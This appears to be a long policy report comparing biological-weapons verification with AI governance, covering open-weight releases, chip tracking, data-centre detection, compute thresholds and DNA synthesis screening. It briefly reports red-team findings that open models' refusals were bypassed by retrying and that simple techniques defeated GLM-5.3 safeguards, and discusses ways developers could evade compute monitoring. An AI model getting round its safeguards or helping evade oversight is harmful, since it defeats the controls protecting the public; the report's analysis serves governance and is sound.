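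Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips took a year or less to match the performance of the best models. A lack of hardware therefore delays people from running a model of a given capability, and limits how many copies they can run, more than it prevents them from ever running one.

Training a new frontier model is far harder than running a finished one, partly because it takes tacit knowledge. Engineers have to judge which data to use, whether a failing training run will recover, and which of thousands of machines is at fault. When Meta trained the language model OPT-175B, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. The company published its engineers' logbook so that others could learn from it. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers at rival companies more than $100 million each, which suggests that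 these researchers knew things that were not in published papers.

Software can replace some of this skill. While training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but only three needed much manual work because automated systems handled the rest. Stolen or released weights remove most of the remaining difficulty, since the developer has already done the training. Changing a finished model takes much less skill than making one. AISI says that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

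A copied model also can't do laboratory work. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so a copy can carry out an attack itself, whereas making a pathogen still requires people, equipment and materials. @IT reports a similar reply to Anthropic's warnings about open weights, that biological and nuclear weapons face much higher practical barriers than software attacks. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, so we can't use the lag in hacking to predict when an open model might help someone make a biological weapon. However, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with, so a user would have less trouble getting whatever help it can give.

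### The arguments over open release

Open-weight models let users keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, instead of depending on a few companies with closed models.

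When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came under attack in 2026, it tried to get help from closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used one of Z.ai's GLM models instead. In late July the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. According to @IT, by the end of that week 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, had signed a letter against restricting open ones.

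The main argument against open release is that nobody can reverse it. A company that keeps its weights can monitor how people use the model, fix weak safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this with the copies people have downloaded. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Closed models have weaknesses too, but their developers can repair them after release.

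Most models can't cause serious harm, and the benefits easily justify releasing them. The case against release is much stronger for the first open model with a dangerous new ability, because a developer who waits can still publish the weights later but can never get them back once they're out. Waiting also gives defenders time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues write that the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

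A head start of a few months would help less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days, though users may take longer to install the fix. A new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop and distribute.

### Control has to come before release

In biology, control can still work after the information is public. Someone with a pathogen's sequence must obtain materials, find a laboratory and do months of work, and suppliers, inspectors or police may interrupt them at any point. UN inspectors destroyed Iraq's main biological weapons production plant in 1996, years after Iraq built it.

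With AI, the most important decisions come before the weights spread. They include whether a developer may train a model, how it tests the model, how well it protects the weights and whether it releases them. An inspector who learned of a dangerous release a month later could recommend a penalty, but thousands of people might already have copies. A government accused of stealing weights would also struggle to prove that it had deleted every copy, much as Iraq struggled to prove that it had destroyed its biological weapons.

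In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios reported that selected security partners would have access in the meantime. The company then published the weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no limits on users, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is a short time to find and fix flaws across the world's software. Z.ai also decided for itself how long to wait and what result would be good enough. An AI agency, or the national regulators it certified, would need some authority over that decision.

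The agency would also need to cover every developer near the frontier. If only American companies had to keep models with a dangerous ability closed, then judging by the lag figures, a foreign company could release a similar model within months. The parties to the Convention have spent almost four years on their current draft, so an agency that had to negotiate a new agreement for each dangerous ability would probably finish after the weights were public. The agency would therefore need rules that already applied when a developer began training.

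## Can AI hardware be inspected in a way that biology cannot?

Rules that apply before training begins are useful only if someone can detect that training is under way. This is easier in AI than in biology because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips running for months, and inspectors can count the chips, see the buildings and measure the electricity.

### Chips, buildings and megawatts

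Someone who steals a vial of anthrax bacteria can grow more, but someone who steals a thousand chips has only a thousand chips. Making more takes some of the most complicated factories in the world. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that an agreement could therefore track new chips from the factory, or halt production if tracking failed. (A GPU is the kind of chip most developers train on.)

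The largest data centres are also very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with enough power for about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. These capacity figures are estimates, and about one in five is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, but even so, a site this large could not pass for a brewery. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

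Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union verified compliance with some agreements mainly by using satellites to track each other's nuclear weapons. A government could watch data centres in the same way without asking permission, but it would learn much less from a satellite photograph of a vaccine plant.

### A scheme in five steps

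*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, presented a technical design within weeks of Baker's report. Later reports have added much detail, but most full schemes include some version of the same five steps.

Under one proposal, officials would record each chip's serial number at the factory and track the chip to a data centre. The chip could then help prove where it is by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough answer means the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years.

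Nvidia, the leading chip designer, already has a tool that reports where chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the company will require some foreign cloud providers to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, while Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks compulsory. In November 2026, the Senate's version of the yearly defence bill included the act, but it was not yet law, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

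The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so, and he admits that the representatives put nothing in writing.

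**2. Each government would declare its data centres** above an agreed size, listing their owners and the number of chips in each. This needs no new technology, and Baker points out that states have declared more sensitive places. Nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

**3. Analysts would confirm the sites from outside.** They would look for data centres missing from the declarations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes looking for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation in satellite images. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. Where it had another figure to compare, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Building permits and company statements also help.

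Epoch AI thinks it has found sites with about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity using public sources and commercial images, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 78%. Intelligence agencies could presumably find more. Small sites are much harder to find, however. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model that researchers use as a unit of measurement.

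In Shavit's design, software built into each chip would occasionally copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and calculate a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. The developer would keep the copy and a transcript of the training run that listed its data, settings and intermediate results. An inspector could later read the hash from the chip, demand the matching weights and the transcript that explained them, and rerun parts of the transcript to check whether it was genuine.

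Inspectors would not need to check every chip, because any one chip that took part in a forbidden run could expose it. If a share *q* of the chips took part and each of those holds a record of the run, checking *s* chips at random catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*. If 1% of the chips took part, 230 checks give about a 90% chance of catching the run, whether the owner has a hundred thousand chips or ten million.

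Shavit estimated how many inspectors the whole world would need, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching any training run of 10^25 arithmetic operations within a month of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. There are now about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, which would roughly double the number of inspectors, but that is still a manageable staff for an international agency.

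Inspectors would need to check that the work a developer declares matches what its chips did, because the developer could report an innocent training run and use some of the same chips for an undeclared one. They would estimate how much computing a site had done and ask the developer to account for all of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several independent ways to do this. Security features inside the chips could log their work, devices on the cables could record what the chips send one another, and sensors could measure how much power the chips draw. Interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the equipment.

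Mahley's objection about trade secrets applies even more strongly to this step, since the records would include the model weights. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes rerunning samples of the declared work on computers supplied by both sides and comparing the results under controls that keep the material confidential. A biological inspector has no comparable way to check a production process without looking at it.

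### Which steps work today?

| Step | Possible now | Still to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Register chips | Tracing about three-quarters of chips to the company that owns them; locating some of them | A complete register, and location checks that resist tampering |
| Declare sites | Yes, if governments agree | No new technology |
| Confirm sites | Finding most sites above about 10 megawatts | Finding small or deliberately hidden sites |
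| Sample records | Visiting a site and checking serial numbers | Secure logs on the chips, and tests that reliably catch a forged transcript |
| Match work to activity | Recognising AI training when the operator cooperates; interviewing staff | Cable devices, sensors and reruns that work against a government determined to cheat |

Outsiders can currently establish roughly where most of the large sites are, but they can't reliably verify what the chips inside are doing. Ansari finds that, of 20 proposed mechanisms, the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. For instance, software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from a computer's power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Nor has anyone published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

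Researchers have begun to study AI chips doing one kind of work disguised as another. For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the electric current in Nvidia chips, some of which were training a model while supposedly answering users' questions.

Estimates differ on when the rest could be ready. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, it could be possible to verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop the necessary features inside chips, and another four years for enough data centres to have them. Cankaya proposes equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centres, which would avoid much of that second wait.

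Nuclear history suggests that an incomplete inspection system can still be worth having. Early inspectors missed secret sites, as in Iraq, but Baker points out that the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. An AI agency could begin with declarations, satellites and visits while engineers worked on the chips, though governments might not let it grow.

### What happens when training needs less compute?

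Most proposals apply only to training runs that use enough compute to worry about, which they define with a threshold. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify the models whose developers have the most duties. But developers keep finding more efficient ways to train, so a given ability takes less compute each year.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today. If that amount falls threefold a year, it will be 27 times smaller after three years, or about 4 × 10^24. If it falls sixfold a year, it will be 216 times smaller, or about 5 × 10^23. Both rates are assumptions, but the table shows why the rate matters so much. Its figures use Shavit's sampling formula and his number for the H100's full speed, and assume ten million H100s worldwide and the same 90% chance of detection.

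| | Operations needed | H100s for a run of about four months | Power for those chips | Chips to check each year, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 7,600 |
| After three years, falling threefold a year | about 4 × 10^24 | 370 | 0.4 megawatts | 206,000 |
| After three years, falling sixfold a year | about 5 × 10^23 | 46 | 0.05 megawatts | 1.65 million |

Real training runs never reach full speed, so they would need more chips or more time, but the ratios between the rows would stay the same.

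A satellite could probably find the 10,000 chips. At around 1,000 chips, Koopmanschap and Barten explain, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Finding an undeclared site from outside would therefore become close to impossible as sites get smaller. If the agency had a complete register of chips, it could still do the sampling, but at a much higher cost. With each inspector checking 1,000 chips a year, it would need about 8 inspectors in the table's first row and 1,650 in the last.

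If the agency left its threshold at 10^26 operations, it would miss training runs that produced the ability the threshold was meant to catch. Lowering it would bring many more universities and small companies under inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes much lower limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals, it would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor any cluster equivalent to more than about 16 H100s.

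Shavit replies that society most needs time to prepare for new abilities, which will probably still appear first in the largest training runs. That is a good reason to monitor the frontier. But a compute threshold can only delay a dangerous ability and give warning of it, because it can't keep the ability rare for long. Biological weapons don't become easier to make nearly this fast, so in this respect AI inspectors have the harder job.

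### Ways round the threshold

A developer could spread training over many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. Even the largest of these is a hundredth the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, so the method is not yet an obvious way to train frontier models. Dispersal would also hinder detection by satellite more than detection by sampling, because a registered chip can expose a training run wherever the chip is located.

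A limit on training is less effective at catching gains made afterward. A model often gives better answers if it does more computation on each question, and that computation happens during use. A developer can also improve an existing model with a little more training, or transfer abilities from a larger one by distillation. In each case, the training run that an inspector examined might be below the threshold even though the finished system was as capable as one trained above it. An agreement could cover large-scale use as well as training, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but it could not cover someone running a few copies.

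Smuggled chips would undermine the register. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors have charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips worldwide may be unaccounted for. These chips are probably spread among many owners, but if they were as fast as H100s, 1% of them at one hidden site could complete the run of 10^26 operations in about four months.

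A chip register that began tomorrow would cover new chips much better than existing ones. Shavit expects old, untracked chips to matter less as newer ones overtake them. More efficient training counteracts this, because it lets the old chips produce more capable models.

A location check could confirm that a chip is in its authorised place without revealing that someone else is using it. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres when they could not buy them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Epoch AI says it often can't tell who uses a data centre, even when it knows the building well.

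Someone also has to act on the evidence. Governments have been unwilling to demand challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, without any government having to make an accusation. This would remove a political obstacle, but it would work only if false alarms were rare, and nobody yet knows how common they would be.

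### What would a complete count of chips leave out?

Even if every step worked and inspectors knew the location and owner of every advanced chip, they still wouldn't know what the chips were being used for. Shavit writes that there is "no easily-observable difference" between training a model to benefit society and training one for criminals. Both use the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Fermenters pose the same problem, and knowing exactly how many exist would not solve it.

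AI inspectors could learn more about past work than biological inspectors can, because they could rerun a computation. If the logs were genuine, the code and data would show nearly everything the chips had done, whereas a cleaned fermenter may contain little trace of last month's batch. But even a complete record of the work doesn't always reveal its purpose. Two companies could use identical code and data to train models that find software flaws, one intending to repair the flaws and the other to exploit them.

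Negotiators could avoid the question of purpose by writing rules about things inspectors can measure. Shavit's examples include total compute, whether the training data contain code for attacking computers, and the model's score on an agreed test. But unlike the general purpose criterion, such rules forbid some harmless work, permit some harmful work, and need revision as the technology changes.

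Choosing the right measurement is also hard. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device to record all data entering and leaving a group of chips, explicitly leaves aside which computations governments should allow. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that AI abilities are growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them. Nuclear inspectors measure physical quantities that experts on both sides accept, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful results in advance. An inspector might therefore prove that a model scored below the agreed limit without proving that it was safe.

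The count also would not help much once the weights from a forbidden run had spread. Shavit's scheme deliberately excludes consumer chips, because monitoring them would mean watching what individuals do on their own computers, which he considers unacceptable.

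## What is the web of prevention, and can it replace inspection?

Biology has nothing like a register of computer chips, and the Convention has no inspectors, so governments have relied on many smaller, overlapping controls to prevent biological weapons. These include criminal laws, export licences, checks on DNA orders and rules for risky experiments. Specialists call these controls, together with norms and professional practices, the web of prevention.

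### Where the idea came from

In 1993 Graham Pearson, who ran Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory at Porton Down, called for a "web of deterrence". Cold War strategists had used the phrase for NATO's mixture of conventional and nuclear forces. *Introduction* (Feakes, Rappert and McLeish, 2007), the opening chapter of a book on the subject, traces the phrase's later history.

Pearson, who introduced the web of prevention, argued that no arms control treaty could be completely effective, so governments should combine treaties with export controls, protection against attack, and a firm response to any country that acquired or used the weapons. A government tempted to cheat would then have trouble buying supplies, would face an enemy with vaccines and masks, and could expect punishment. Pearson still thought the web needed verification, and he listed comprehensive, global and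 verifiable arms control as its first element.

Malcolm Dando, later Pearson's colleague at the University of Bradford, used the idea in a 1999 British Medical Association book, most of which he wrote. By then people worried less about the Soviet army and more about smaller states and terrorists. Pearson renamed his version a "web of reassurance" and added controls on how laboratories store and handle dangerous microbes.

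In 2002 the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to governments and scientists to prevent the hostile use of biotechnology, and called for a "web of prevention". It aimed much of the appeal at working biologists, who might not know that their research could help someone make weapons. The Red Cross complained that specialists tended to focus on one measure, such as the Convention or laboratory safety, and seldom worked together. It compared the web to fire prevention, where a city needs building rules and alarms as well as a fire brigade.

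The timing helps explain why the idea caught on. Feakes and colleagues write that international efforts in the 1990s focused almost exclusively on strengthening the Convention. Negotiators worked for six years on a single protocol modelled on the chemical treaty, when they could have pursued a series of partial agreements. After the protocol failed and terrorists attacked the United States in 2001, governments started many smaller initiatives. *A web of prevention* (Rappert and McLeish, 2007) collects studies of those that concern scientific research, from export controls to the education of biologists.

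### Why overlap might make a system robust

The web is an example of polycentric governance, in which many independent bodies make decisions and none commands the rest. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who coined the term "tacit knowledge", was an early user of the word "polycentric". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later made the idea influential by studying American police departments and communities that share water or fishing grounds. She found that many small authorities often managed as well as one large one, or better.

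Defenders of the web of prevention argue that independent decision-makers can act without waiting for everyone to agree, and can copy what works elsewhere. For example, no country can veto a DNA company's decision to check its customers. This is an advantage over the Convention, where one government can block a decision.

They also argue that overlapping safeguards protect against the failure of any one of them. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, use a "polycentric Swiss cheese model", in which every safeguard has holes, like a slice of cheese, but few holes go all the way through a stack of slices. Suppose someone making a weapon has to get past five checks, each of which misses half of illicit attempts. If the checks fail independently, only about 3% of attempts will get past all five (0.5⁵).

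The calculation assumes that nobody can avoid a check and that the checks don't fail together. If suppliers in only some countries screen their customers, a customer can avoid screening by buying from another country. Zakaria and colleagues warn that protection then depends on "the least stringent combination available".

### Who runs each strand, and who checks it

| Strand | Who runs it | Whom it binds | Who checks |
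|---|---|---|---|
| National criminal law | Each government | People and companies in that country | Police, customs officers and courts |
| Security Council resolution 1540 | A committee of the Council | All states, which must control private groups | The committee reads states' reports but doesn't inspect |
| Australia Group | Its member governments | Exporters in member countries, through national law | National licensing officials |
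| Secretary-General's investigations of alleged use | The UN Secretary-General, with experts whom governments nominate | No one in advance | The experts, if the country admits them |
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA companies | Their customers | Mostly the companies themselves |
| Oversight of risky research | Funders, ministries and universities | Researchers, often as a condition of funding | Review committees |
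| Codes of conduct | Scientific societies and employers | Scientists who accept them | Usually nobody |
| Disease surveillance | National health services and the World Health Organization (WHO) | Nearly all states | States assess themselves; outside reviews are voluntary |

Criminal law has the harshest penalties, such as life imprisonment under Britain's Biological Weapons Act of 1974. But the police have to learn of the crime first. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that unlicensed laboratories in the United States operated until someone found them by accident. American border officers can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard procedures for identifying it.

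In 2004 the fifteen members of the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, using the Council's power to bind every state, including those that never joined the Convention. They імposed these worldwide duties without a treaty conference. However, the resolution is about keeping weapons away from private groups, and gives nobody the right to search for a government's own weapons. Smith and colleagues match each function of the biological weapons regime to the instruments that support it. They list resolution 1540 and the Australia Group as reinforcing export controls, but for laboratory oversight they list only the Convention's own Articles I and IV, which leave the work to each government.

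The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly from imported ingredients. Its 43 members agree on lists of microbes and equipment that need an export licence. They tell one another when they refuse a licence, so that a buyer can't simply try the next country. The arrangement isn't legally binding, and China, a major supplier, is not a member.

Controls on knowledge and equipment can also weaken other parts of the web, such as disease surveillance, which depends on the skills those controls withhold. In 2006 the Cambridge engineer Ross Anderson objected to a call by Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, for more restraint in science. Anderson wrote that if Western universities refused to train Sudanese students in pathology, Sudan would have no capable public health service, and the rest of the world might suffer when a new virus spread from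 there.

Only one strand of the web lets international experts investigate what a government may have done with biological weapons. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged attack. In the best-known case, which involved chemical weapons, a team in Syria confirmed in 2013 that someone had used sarin, though its mandate did not let it say who. The Secretary-General has no permanent inspectors and borrowed many of that team from the OPCW. There is no equivalent body for biological weapons. The mechanism also covers only the use of weapons, so investigators can't use it to search for a secret programme.

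The United States issued a new policy on high-risk biological research in July 2026. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, describes its principles in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026): some research is too risky to do, everyone in biomedicine must monitor risks, and scientists, institutions and funders must answer for how they report those risks. The policy might stop a careless experiment, or at least make someone reconsider it. It probably would not stop a scientist in a secret weapons programme, who would not apply to the institutes for a grant.

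Codes of conduct rely on people to report what they see. The parties to the Convention discussed such codes in 2005 and invited 23 scientific and professional bodies to take part, which was unusual for a meeting of governments. But Brian Martin argues in a chapter of Rappert and McLeish's book that official channels rarely protect whistleblowers as well as people expect. Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet programme only after escaping to Britain.

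Disease surveillance is useful whether or not anyone makes a weapon, which makes it easier to pay for. Under the International Health Regulations, states must detect outbreaks and report serious ones to the WHO. But the WHO can't enter a country without permission, and a government can withhold evidence. A joint study by the WHO and China in 2021 did not settle how COVID-19 began.

### How companies screen DNA orders

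Screening is the strand that governments are now strengthening most. Biologists often order DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer supplies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a company that screens orders compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks legitimate, and then fills, delays or refuses the order.

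A match doesn't prove bad intent, since a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. So someone at the company has to judge what the DNA is for, much as an inspector applying the general purpose criterion would. The company can at least question a named customer and refuse the order if the answers are poor.

Nucleic acid screening began with companies and researchers. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) write in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that private groups responded to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and had developed screening software by the middle of that decade. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common standards. The US government published its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010.

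Zakaria and colleagues cite a count in which only 69 of more than 700 known DNA providers, about a tenth, had screening that outsiders could identify. The share of orders that someone checks is probably higher, because large companies are more likely to screen and some firms may screen without advertising it. China has about 34% of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk, and no national rules on screening. But Mehta and Hopkins (2026) note in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that BGI and Tsingke, two major Chinese suppliers, belong to the consortium and attest that they screen.

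Companies that don't screen often have no objection to it. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported that their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few governments there had clear rules. Screening also costs money and slows orders, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner.

Even companies that screen may not do it well. Zakaria and colleagues report a test in which 36 of 38 providers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, shipped a fictitious organisation material that screening should have stopped. The test shows that consortium membership didn't guarantee effective screening, though a single test can't show how often companies miss real threats, which are presumably very rare.

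*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of providers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The nearest current figures are about 10% and 5%, though they don't measure quite the same things.

Sentinel Bio also wants governments and companies to withhold information that would let an attacker work out which suppliers are lax. That is sensible, but it means the public and other governments can't easily check how well this part of the web works.

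### The rules in 2026

On 5 November 2026 the United States replaced a 2024 framework with a stricter policy. Britain and the European Union have moved more slowly towards compulsory screening.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Policy in force in stages, fully from October 2027 | Guidance since 2024; ministers are considering a law | Law proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
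| Who must comply | Recipients of federal money for life sciences, and suppliers who want their business | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU, if the law passes |
| Outside checks | A federal agency will test suppliers and their screening tools | None | National authorities would audit companies |
| Penalty | Loss of funding, and up to five years' exclusion from it | None | Up to 5% of worldwide yearly revenue |

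The American policy makes researchers with federal funding buy DNA only from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening tools and maintain the list of worrying sequences. Companies have usually drawn up their own lists, so one might flag an order that another accepted. Under the policy, benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screening tool hasn't authorised.

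Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*. But he doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says that screening is only one tool among many, and wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

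The policy's biggest limitation is that it doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A future president could also revise the policy. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace its predecessor, the 2024 framework, within 90 days, and they finished about 15 months late.

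Two bills in Congress would extend screening to every supplier, but neither had become law as of 12 November, according to NTI. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing a letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already pay for screening would benefit if their competitors had to pay as well.

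Britain's options include amending existing law to require suppliers to verify their customers' legitimacy and report worrying orders to the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European proposal would cover the whole market, but legislators were still discussing it in October 2026. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that one member at a committee meeting of Austria's upper house cited the Austrian states' warning against giving the European Commission ever more powers.

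American rules can also influence suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that a domestic requirement could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders, because foreign companies would comply to keep those customers. The new policy, which came out a month after they published this, covers only purchases by recipients of federal money, so its effect abroad will probably be smaller than they hoped. Even so, a government with a large market can spread a standard this way without negotiating a treaty.

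### Can the web replace inspectors?

The web of prevention can help stop terrorists whom international inspectors would miss. Inspectors visit the sites of governments and declared companies, so they would have had no reason to visit Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s. A DNA supplier, a customs officer or a police detective might stop such a group today.

The web is weaker against governments, because they run most of it. In the earlier example, an illicit project had a 3% chance of getting past five independent checks. If a government runs the project and also controls three of the checks, perhaps the police, the research committees and the health service, those three will let it through every time. Its chance of success rises to 25%, and would rise further if the government could make its own DNA and equipment. Soviet criminal law posed no danger to the Soviet programme, and after the Sverdlovsk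 accident Soviet officials supplied the false story about bad meat.

NTI (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a collection of essays on deterring biological weapons. It expects that states seeking these weapons will be hard to stop with controls on materials or knowledge, because many have plenty of money and the research is dual-use. It recommends changing governments' incentives instead, so that they don't want the weapons.

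The case that the web is enough came mainly from the United States in 2001. Donald Mahley, rejecting the protocol, said that traditional arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". That November the Bush administration proposed alternatives, including stricter national criminal laws, better oversight of dangerous microbes, a code of ethics for scientists, and a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. The argument was that if inspectors would miss most secret programmes anyway, governments should put their effort where controls work. The anthrax letters that autumn made this more persuasive, since treaty inspections were unlikely to catch one person with a few grams of spores.

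But this argument shows that governments need the web, not that they can do without inspectors. Without access to a government's own laboratories, outsiders will find even fewer state programmes than imperfect inspectors would. Of the American proposals, only the UN procedure might have let outsiders investigate a government.

Dando, an early promoter of the web, came to think that it had let governments neglect the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that doesn't want inspectors can point to its codes and workshops as proof that it takes the subject seriously. Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, write that two decades "have been wasted" because the Biological Weapons Convention, a crucial part of the web, stayed weak.

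The web probably didn't cause the neglect, however. The protocol failed in 2001, before most of the newer measures existed and after diplomats had spent a decade concentrating on the treaty. The United States and Russia also had their own reasons for resisting inspection. Governments have been slow to build the web, too. The first voluntary American guidance came eight years after scientists first synthesized a virus from its published sequence, and the present policy came another sixteen years later.

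The evidence best supports Pearson's original view that the web of prevention and a verified treaty depend on each other. UN inspectors in Iraq needed foreign suppliers' records to recognize that the government's cover story was false, and the records were useful because the inspectors had the authority to demand an explanation.

DNA companies' records could one day help an inspectorate in the same way, but no international body currently has the right to ask for them. In the United States, approved screening tools will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. In a country with a secret weapons programme, such reports would go to the government running the programme.

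## Would a web of prevention work for AI?

AI has no international inspectorate, but governments and companies have been building a web of prevention for it, much of which is new. In August 2026, the European Union gained the power to enforce its rules on the most capable models. Six American companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September, and two more American states will begin enforcing their own AI laws in January 2027.

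### The strands at the end of 2026

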